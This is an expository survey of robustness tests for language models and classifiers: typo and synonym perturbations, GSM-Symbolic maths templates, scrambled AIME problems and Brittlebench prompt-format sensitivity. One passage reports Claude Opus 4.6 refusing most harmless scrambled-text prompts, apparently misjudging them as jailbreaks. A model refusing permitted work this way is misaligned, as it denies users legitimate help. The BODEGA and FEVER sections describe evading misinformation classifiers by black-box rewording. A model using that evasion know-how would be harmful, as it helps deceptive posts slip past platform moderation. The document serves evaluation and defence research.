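Goel and colleagues recommend attacks mainly for security. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, propose using them to evaluate any model. In their view, researchers had concentrated on beating each other's attacks and defences. A typical evaluation used one attack, chosen by intuition, and a developer could learn little from its success rate about which inputs make a model fail.

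Their toolkit, RobTest, covers eight kinds of change:

- to letters: typos, look-alike characters and spellings that sound the same
- to words: synonyms, other words that fit the context, and changed endings
- to sentences: a different structure, or an irrelevant addition at the end

Each kind of transformation has a tag showing who is likely to produce it. The tags assign synonyms to ordinary users, irrelevant additions to attackers, and typos to either group. A developer can therefore look up the results for the people who will use or abuse the model.

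RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions of each text at each editing strength. It either edits by rule or uses the model's confidence scores to find the most important words and edits those. It reports average-case and worst-case accuracy. The table gives results for typos in short film reviews. The smaller version of RoBERTa scored 95.3% on these reviews before any edits.

| Strength of editing | By rule: average | By rule: worst case | Guided by scores: average | Guided by scores: worst case |
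|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.3 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 |
| 0.6 | 54.4 | 0.1 | 48.0 | 5.8 |

At the lowest strength, rule-based typos lowered RoBERTa's average accuracy by only about 5 points, yet it got every version right for only 35.5% of the reviews. Edits guided by the model's scores lowered average accuracy more but worst-case accuracy less. Chen and colleagues think this is because the guided method keeps changing the same few words and so tries fewer different edits.

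A rule that doesn't use the model can find more failures than a method that does, if the tester runs the rule often enough. Running it 100 times and keeping the worst result amounts to a random search, so the worst-case column for rules shows the results of a simple black-box attack.

Human judges accepted as valid only 20.0% of the examples from a synonym attack, 25.5% from one that substituted words fitting the context, and 31.5% from one that used typos. The figure for typos is much lower than the 94% that Moradi and Samwald found for mild edits, perhaps because the edits were heavier and the standard was stricter. Chen and colleagues count a positive review with seven damaged words ("I lve the way that it took cances...") as invalid, though many readers could still tell that it is positive.

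Heavier editing usually made examples less valid, so RobTest gives lightly edited texts more weight. If θ₁ is the accuracy at the highest strength and θₙ the accuracy at the lowest, the final score is Vₙ, where:

V₁ = θ₁

Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

With β = 0.5, the lightest edits count for half of the final score and the next lightest for a quarter. The final score for worst-case rule-based typos is 21.4. Developers who want to give heavily edited texts more weight in high-stakes uses need a larger β. Chen and colleagues advise a smaller one for this purpose, but in their formula a smaller β gives those texts less weight.

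In their comparison, the amount of editing predicted human judgements of validity better than grammar checks or similarity scores did. It is still only a rough guide, because a single substitution can reverse a review's meaning.

### Classifiers that people try to evade

RobTest's tags are guesses about who would make an edit. Some classifiers face real adversaries. Platforms use them to find false or manipulative posts, and the people who write those posts have a reason to reword them until one gets through. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA for this situation. It has four tasks, with about 400 texts to attack in each:

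- recognising news articles from highly partisan outlets
- recognising sentences that use a propaganda technique
- deciding whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim
- recognising Twitter threads that start from a rumour

The simulated attacker cannot see the classifier's weights but knows its general design and training data. The attacker can send unlimited queries and see a confidence score for each answer. In the version of the test closest to real evasion, an attack counts only if the text is not credible and the classifier flags the original but not the altered version.

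An evasive rewording is useless to its writer if it no longer carries the message. Most studies handle this by setting a minimum similarity and counting successes above it, but the right minimum is hard to choose for news or propaganda. BODEGA includes similarity in the score:

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the attack changes the classifier's decision and 0 otherwise. A trained language model estimates semantic similarity, and character similarity depends on how many single-character edits separate the original and altered texts. Both range from 0 to 1. An attack that changes the decision with similarities of 0.7 and 0.9 scores 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and a failed attack scores 0. The final score is the average over all the texts attacked.

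The researchers ran eight published attack methods against a small network, a fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of Google's Gemma. The table gives the highest score any method reached in the evasion test, so a higher score means a more vulnerable classifier.

| Task | Small network (1 million parameters) | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
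| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and larger language models are often more vulnerable than BERT. The gap is largest for fact checking, where the best attack on the larger Gemma model scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, even though Gemma was more accurate on ordinary claims.

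The full results are more mixed. The bigger Gemma was much harder to fool on partisan news, and its average over the four tasks, 0.45, is slightly below BERT's 0.47. When any change of decision counted as a success, it was less vulnerable than BERT on two tasks and more vulnerable on the other two. The models also differed in more than size, because the researchers trained Gemma by adjusting only a small number of added weights. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a larger and more accurate classifier is not reliably harder to evade. Chen and colleagues found that the larger of two RoBERTa models was more robust to all eight kinds of change, but those models were from the same family.

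An adversarial example can get a high BODEGA score even if the attack changed its meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples from each task, all from one attack on the small network, and found that 14 of the 80 had changed the meaning substantially. Eight of those were rumours and five were fact-checking claims. In one of the claims, the attack had changed a film's date from 1986 to 1987, which made the claim false, so the classifier was right to change its answer. The share of invalid examples is probably higher among those with lower scores.

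The simulated attacker also has more access than a real one usually gets. Platforms rarely reveal confidence scores and can limit submissions. Such a limit could prevent attacks on the longer texts, which typically needed hundreds or thousands of queries each. Przybyła and colleagues recommend testing each filter with current attacks before deployment and training it on adversarial examples. They also recommend using the filter to decide what human moderators look at first, since people can easily spot many of the altered texts.

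### Rules that work as attacks

A security test that uses only search-based attacks would miss attacks that are easier to carry out. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, the most effective attack required no queries to a model. The researchers tested six systems from FEVER, a contest in which programs check short claims against Wikipedia. They identified the most common sentence patterns in the training claims and wrote 61 rules to change them. One rule turns "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". Nineteen of the rules keep the claim's meaning, and the other 42 negate it, which reverses the correct label.

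They compared these rules with two automatic methods. One replaces words using the WordNet database and then paraphrases the claim by translating it into another language and back. The other is Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's search for rewrite rules. The comparison measured potency:

potency = c × average of (1 − system's score)

Here c is the share of altered claims that are grammatical and correctly labelled. The researchers estimated it by checking about 100 claims per method.

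| Method | Average loss from a perfect score | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unaltered claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Rules found by searching one FEVER system | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| WordNet and paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

Systems appeared to err most often on the paraphrases, but only a third of the paraphrases were correct. Both automatic methods were less potent than the unaltered claims. Potency is an approximate measure because it assumes that systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect claims. If many apparent errors were the right responses to mislabelled claims, the automatic methods' true potency was even lower than measured.

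The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the search, which queried only one system, while the table averages scores over six. On the system it queried, the rules it found lowered the score to 47.9, slightly below the 48.9 for the hand-written rules. The search took more than two months on the full data, or about a day on a tenth of it.

The 61 rules can be called an attack if the word refers to their purpose, but they are rule-based transformations. They suit an adversary who cannot query a classifier but knows what data it was trained on. A developer concerned with security should therefore test with such rules as well as with searches.

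The study also shows that a system can look robust for a poor reason. The system that best withstood the altered claims had come only fourth in the contest. It often answered "not enough information", for which FEVER gives full credit without requiring evidence. Thorne and colleagues found that negations lowered accuracy more than rewordings did for five of the six systems. They suggest that the systems relied on overlapping words, the same shortcut that HANS exposed in BERT.

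### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

European law also treats accidental errors and deliberate attacks separately. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. These include certain product safety components and systems for uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification.

The robustness rule in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from contact with people or other systems. Suggested measures include backup systems and fail-safe plans. The cybersecurity rule covers deliberate manipulation. It calls for measures against adversarial examples, tampering with training data or models, and breaches of confidentiality, according to the summary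 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

Tests that use ordinary typing errors and measure average-case accuracy best fit the robustness rule, while tests that use attacks and measure worst-case accuracy fit the cybersecurity rule. The same edit can matter for both rules (RobTest gives typos two tags, for example), but a company would need separate evidence for each.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Companies need the standards for testing because phrases such as "as resilient as possible" do not specify which perturbations to try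 or what accuracy is enough.

Systems already on the market before these dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the new regulation, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Its maker must still satisfy the rule on errors and faults.

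## Maths problems rewritten by template

Most of the tests so far edit questions that have been on the internet for years. A model that saw those questions and their answers in training may score well without being able to solve similar ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school maths problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. They concluded that the models of the time could not genuinely reason, but other researchers disputed both the statistics and the conclusion.

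### How a template guards against memorisation

GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems to which Shi and colleagues added distractors, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Anyone can download them with worked solutions, so test problems can accidentally end up in the web text that companies use for training.

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls the tube contained. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

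The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues made from this problem keeps the wording but replaces the details with variables:

- the name comes from a list, and the relative is a nephew, cousin or brother
- the numbers of blocks (x), animals (y) and rings (z) each range from 5 to 99
- the number of balls (the answer) ranges from 85 to 199
- the total ranges from 100 to 499
- x + y + z + answer must equal the total

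The table shows the original and two variants that fit these rules.

| | Original | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and relative | Sophie, nephew | Amina, cousin | Laura, brother |
| Blocks, animals, rings | 31, 8, 9 | 20, 35, 12 | 64, 47, 88 |
| Total | 62 | 157 | 332 |
| Answer | 62 − 48 = 14 | 157 − 67 = 90 | 332 − 199 = 133 |

A model that recites "14" gets both variants wrong. The ranges allow about 99 million combinations of numbers, and the program calculates the right answer for each. The test is rule-based but not label-preserving, because the answer changes while the steps stay the same.

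Rewritten problems offer less protection against memorisation once they are published. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GSM-SEM* that models can memorise a fixed set of variants too. They also found signs of memorisation while checking their own rewritten problems. Some rewrites had accidentally changed the numbers, yet models still gave the original problem's answer.

### GSM-Symbolic in 2024

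Mirzadeh and colleagues made 100 templates and generated 50 variants from each, giving 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Of these models, 22 had a lower average score on the variants than on the 100 original problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | Original problems | Template variants | Variants with two extra conditions | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
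|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores also varied across the 50 sets, with a gap between the best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names left scores close to those on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more and widened the spread, and changing both had the largest effect.

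Each extra condition adds a step to the calculation, so it should make the problem harder. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. Cutting the rate again to $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the price to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Most models became much less accurate as conditions were added, but o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did not.

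The GSM-NoOp dataset adds irrelevant clauses to maths problems, much as older tests added distracting sentences. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview took 10% off a shopping bill because the problem mentioned that prices had been lower the year before.

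For several models, accuracy hardly changed when the prompt included eight solved variants of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, though some weaker models improved considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models reproduce solution steps from their training data and turn statements into operations without understanding them.

### How much chance explains

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov challenged the analysis in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an article for the blog track of a machine learning conference. Their first objection concerns the spread between sets. If a model has the same chance p of solving each of N problems, the variance of its number of correct answers is:

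N · p · (1 − p)

With N = 100 and p = 0.82, the standard deviation is 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 17 points. Phi-3.5-mini's actual standard deviation was 3.4 points, so chance is enough to explain its spread. The same formula predicts a wider spread on harder problems, as accuracy falls towards 50%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had read this wider spread as a sign that pattern matching was breaking down.

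The spread still reflects how consistently a model solves variants of the same problem. If pₜ is the chance of solving a random variant of template t, the variance between sets is the sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ) over the 100 templates. A model that solved either all or none of the variants of each template would have no spread. For Gemma2-9b-it, the standard deviation of 3.0 implies a sum of about 9, so the model would get one right and one wrong on two random variants of the same problem about 18% of the time (2 × 9 / 100). For GPT-4o, the figure is about 7%. Some of that inconsistency may come from arithmetic slips.

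The second objection is that 100 original problems are too few to establish most of the declines. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on them, with a margin of error of about 6 points, and scored 5.9 points lower on the variants. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants, while one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. When they compared seven models from different families as a group, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

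Two of those four results look doubtful. On the variants, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have the same published scores and standard deviations as their instruction-tuned versions, although each pair's scores on the original problems differ by 13 points or more. This may be a copying error.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of the declines are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it contains, so a series of coin tosses is the wrong comparison. They found that Gemma2-9b sometimes solved a problem but failed a version with different names and the same arithmetic. This is good evidence of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the model cannot reason, since people also make occasional mistakes on problems they understand.

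### Larger numbers

The new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder. The template cannot produce Sophie's original problem, because the total of 62 and the answer of 14 are both below the allowed ranges. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition and used the results to estimate the effect. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three calculations right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that included the original numbers. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was less than one percentage point.

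Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of at least one error rises from about 4% to 7%, which would explain only two or three of the eight percentage points Gemma lost.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and compared each variant with its own original. This is a more sensitive test, because differences in difficulty between problems no longer add noise. Their fuller statistical model is:

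log-odds of a correct answer = aₜ + b · V + c · γ

Here aₜ is the baseline for template t, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the numbers' base-10 logarithms, used as a measure of their size. Sophie's problem has a γ of 5.1, and the two variants in the table above have 6.1 and 7.9. If b stays clearly below zero when the formula includes γ, larger numbers do not fully explain the decline.

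Without γ, eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, compared with about one expected by chance. Adding γ made the change non-significant for four of those eight. The numbers in the variants were measurably larger overall, which contradicts Mirzadeh and colleagues' statement that the range of the numbers had not increased significantly.

The causes also seem to differ between models. Phi-2 still did worse on the variants after Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples. It did not do worse when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so its weakness was probably calculation. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral did significantly worse only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers did not explain their decline, so they are the models most likely to have learned GSM8K's patterns.

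The GSM-NoOp result holds up much better. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when irrelevant clauses were added, and the drops are far too large for chance or harder arithmetic to explain. Some of the failures may be false positives, though. One question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a person could reasonably think the donation was meant to change the calculation.

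### Newer models

Singh and colleagues tested more recent models on GSM-Symbolic. Across 14 model settings, accuracy was 2.4 points lower on average than on GSM8K, while ordinary paraphrases of GSM8K lowered it by 1.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 points, GPT-5 lost 1.3 and o3 lost 2.2 at their usual reasoning settings, but GPT-5.1 lost 5.2.

They also rewrote the stories more thoroughly while keeping the numbers and the answer, so a problem about a spreading plague could become one about a rumour. These rewrites lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K. On GSM-Symbolic, where new names and numbers had already lowered scores by 2.4 points, the rewrites lowered them by about 5.9 more. The filter that selected the rewrites probably exaggerates the loss, because it removed many that three other models had all solved. The remaining rewrites were therefore harder than an ordinary change of story,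 much as adversarial examples found on one model can also work on others.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested a single model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and their originals. The model reasoned step by step, wrote one program, or wrote and ran a program in stages. A problem "broke" if the model solved the original but not the variant, and was "fixed" if it solved the variant but not the original.

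| Method | Original | Variant | Broke | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Program in stages | 96.4% | 95.0% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, and the 1,000 problems are less informative than they seem because they come from only 100 templates. The program-writing methods failed on 9 of the 11 variants of one template, about corn and cannoli. Its wording is unclear because "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis" could refer to the cannoli Allan bought or to all the cannoli he has.

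Another problem probably has a wrong answer in the dataset. Pat is filling a 111-foot flower bed with flowers that are a foot wide and must be 1.5 feet apart. She has 17 flowers and will buy the rest at $6 each. The recorded answer of $342 comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. Allowing 2.5 feet per flower gives 44 flowers and a cost of $162, but a 45th just fits because the last flower needs no gap after it, which brings the cost to $168. Claude answered about $162 every time. Kutakh treats this answer as a failure of understanding, though he also suggests giving such problems to people to check whether the dataset is wrong.

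Errors like these mean that Claude's true accuracy may be higher than the table shows. But memorisation could have inflated its scores, because GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training data ended in February 2025. Testing the model on new variants from the same templates would help determine whether it did.

### Scrambled competition problems

School maths problems have become too easy to separate the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition for secondary school students. It scrambles the text in 13 ways while keeping the numbers and the mathematics unchanged.

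| Group | Transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Add "not not"; swap words for their opposites; wrap words in symbols | "prime" becomes "not not prime" |
| Mixing two problems | Alternate their lines, words or characters | "cat" and "dog" become "cdaotg" |
| Reversal | Reverse the order of sentences, of words, or of the letters in each word | "calculate" becomes "etaluclac" |
| Grids | Write the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or back and forth in rows or columns | "calculate" in columns becomes "cla / aut / lce" |

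The prompt included instructions for undoing each transformation, except for "not not", which needs no explanation. The model had to recover the original problem before solving it. For swapped and wrapped words, the text included a list of their meanings.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost far more: Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B, a small model from Nvidia, lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, which is a problem for users but not evidence of weak reasoning. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions.

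The results for the leading models are somewhat uncertain because the two years of AIME contain only 60 problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Golikov and colleagues ran each problem 8 or 16 times, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but does not make the set of problems more representative. Still, the gap between the leading models and the weakest open ones is much too large to be explained by the small number of problems.

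### Reasoning or decoding

The open-weight models' losses mostly seem to come from decoding the transformed text. All the models did fairly well with substituted words, which leave most of the text readable. The worst results came from transformations that break words into separate letters, which also break up the tokens a model reads. Qwen3-30B scored zero when two problems alternated character by character.

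The clearest comparison is between the two back-and-forth grids, which contain the same problems and differ only in layout. Every other row is in normal reading order when the text runs along rows, but none is when it runs down and up columns. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with rows and 65% with columns, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns. The extra failures with columns must therefore come from recovering the text or from the effect of doing so on the reasoning that follows.

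The response limit of 32,000 tokens may also have lowered scores, since Golikov and colleagues counted any response that reached it as wrong. On text written around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. Researchers could separate the skill of recovering the original problem from the skill of solving it by asking a model only to write out the problem, then comparing its success at that with its success at the whole task.

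Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding by giving models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, which suggests that a long stretch of unrelated work can harm later reasoning. Decoding might have a similar effect, but it is a different kind of work from solving other problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original loss in accuracy this effect explains.

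People would probably find scrambled problems harder too. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for someone with pen and paper, but they did not test anyone. Copying several hundred characters out of a grid is slow, and one misplaced digit would change the answer. A typo or a new name hardly slows a reader down, so a model that fails on those gives better evidence of brittleness than one that fails on a scrambled problem.

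Success on scrambled text is more informative, because a model must both decode and solve the problem. GPT-5.4's small loss is therefore strong evidence that it can handle unusual text when it knows the rule, although keyboard typos lowered its score by about 15 points in Zhu and colleagues' test. The small loss is weaker evidence against memorisation because this benchmark, unlike GSM-Symbolic, keeps the original numbers and answers, so a model that decodes a familiar AIME problem can still recall its solution.

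## Brittlebench and the effect of prompt wording on current models

A model's score can depend on details of layout that a reader would hardly notice. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the spacing, punctuation, capital letters and numbering of prompts. On one task, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, varied by 76 percentage points between formats. Researchers at Meta later built Brittlebench, which tests newer models with changes to layout as well as typos and rewording.

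### Scores that depend on a colon

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks in which a model chooses from a fixed set of answers. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new question. A set of rules then generated other layouts that an ordinary user might plausibly choose. The researchers measured the spread:

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

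The table shows some of the larger effects of a single change, each on a different task.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Label two sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
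| Write "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

Adding a space helped on one task and removing one helped on another, so a developer cannot learn one best format and use it for every task. Typical effects were much smaller than the largest ones. The median spread was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

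Prompt formats affect models differently, so the choice of format can change which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B with the larger Llama 2 70B. When one model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

Running 320 formats on 1,000 examples each would take 320,000 queries per task. The researchers instead used a search that tests every format on a few examples, then uses most of its queries on the formats that look best or worst. With 51,200 queries, this search came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the same number of queries evenly between formats came within four points. The search is a black-box attack because it uses the model's answers to find the format on which the model does worst, but it is limited to harmless-looking layouts.

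A step-by-step search like TextFooler's would work poorly on prompt formats. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small change. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of the chains, the share expected by chance.

### Fifteen edits in four groups

Romanou and colleagues published Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. It applies 15 edits to existing benchmarks.

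| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos; deleted common words such as "of"; spaces around punctuation; random runs of spaces; merged words; split words |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | GPT-4o changes the words, changes the sentence structure or rewords freely |

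Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU (many school and university subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are GSM8K and HumanEval (writing short programs). The main results cover the multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three sizes of Qwen3 and three Llama models.

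Some of the edits are heavy. The typo program leaves equations unchanged but alters each word with a default probability of 50%, whereas Zhu and colleagues altered 10% of words.

To check that the edits hadn't changed the questions' answers, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 edited questions. The questions contained typos or deleted, merged or split words, the four edits most likely to do damage. GPT-5 found five questions, about 0.2%, that had lost something a reader needed. In some cases the edit had split "greater than" or deleted a word such as "of" from a statement about quantities. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time.

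This rate is not directly comparable with the roughly 40% of false positives that Cho and colleagues found. They examined only reported failures, where bad edits are concentrated, while the Brittlebench check covered edited questions in general. Still, if 0.2% of the edits are invalid, they can account for only about 0.2 percentage points of any loss in accuracy.

### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

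An accuracy score of 60% could come from a model that always gets the same 60% of questions right, or from one whose answers change with the wording. Brittlebench separates these cases by splitting the variance of the results. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings of question i that the model answers correctly, and let p̄ be the average of pᵢ over all questions. Then:

total variance = p̄(1 − p̄)

item part = average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

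prompt part = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

brittleness score = prompt part / total variance

The item part reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model. The prompt part comes from questions that the model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. The two parts add up to the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four wordings.

| Question | Correct answers | pᵢ | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
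|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The average p̄ is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. The prompt part is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The brittleness score is 0.0625 / 0.234, or about 27%, and all of it comes from question C. Question D adds nothing to the prompt part because the model answers it wrong under every wording.

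Prompt wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Its share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions accounted for most of the variance on the other four benchmarks.

A model can have a high brittleness score even if it rarely fails. If a model answered 99% of the wordings of every question correctly, its brittleness score would be 100%, because no question would be harder than any other. A model that guessed at random would also have a score close to 100%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that MMLU and GPQA have high scores because many models have reached a similar level on them, but guessing on hard questions could also explain the scores.

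### Losses by model and type of edit

The table shows each model's accuracy on the unedited questions and the points it lost to the most damaging edit in each group. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Unedited accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
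| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The largest loss, about 21 points, occurred when Romanou and colleagues put quotation marks around the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, halving its accuracy. With solved examples in the prompt, the same edit lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 27 points.

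Each figure in the table comes from the worst edit in its group, so it is the result of a small search over rules. The word-level group has six edits. The full results for the two commercial models look milder than the figures in the table.

| Word-level edit | Points lost, Claude Opus 4.5 | Points lost, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| Deleted common words | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
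| Random runs of spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Merged words | 1.92 | 3.78 |
| Split words | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| Average of the six | 3.22 | 5.53 |

Claude's average loss was therefore about half of its headline figure, and GPT-5's was about 60% of its own. The difference between the two models is also uncertain because losses varied widely between the six benchmarks. The 95% intervals for their worst word-level losses run from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

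GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that evaluators often use to save computing power. It scored lower on the unedited questions than the smallest Qwen3 model, which has four billion parameters and scored 75.71%, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-5 performs at its best. Oddly, every edit outside the padding group lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, even the spaces around punctuation that hardly affected Claude. A loss this uniform may come from something other than the wording, such as how GPT-5 presented its answers.

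More reasoning might not remove the problem. In a separate experiment, Romanou and colleagues applied three of the most damaging word-level edits to prompts and had Claude Opus 4.5 answer with and without written reasoning. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 2.79 points to 2.38. The edits also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning itself, as rated by GPT-5, and answers with poorer reasoning were more often wrong.

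Edits could also change how the models ranked. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit, and a single edit altered the order in 63% of cases. That figure includes every swap, even between two models with almost equal scores. Swapping two neighbours among six models lowers the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.94. Added line breaks changed the rankings much more, with an average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.82 for typos.

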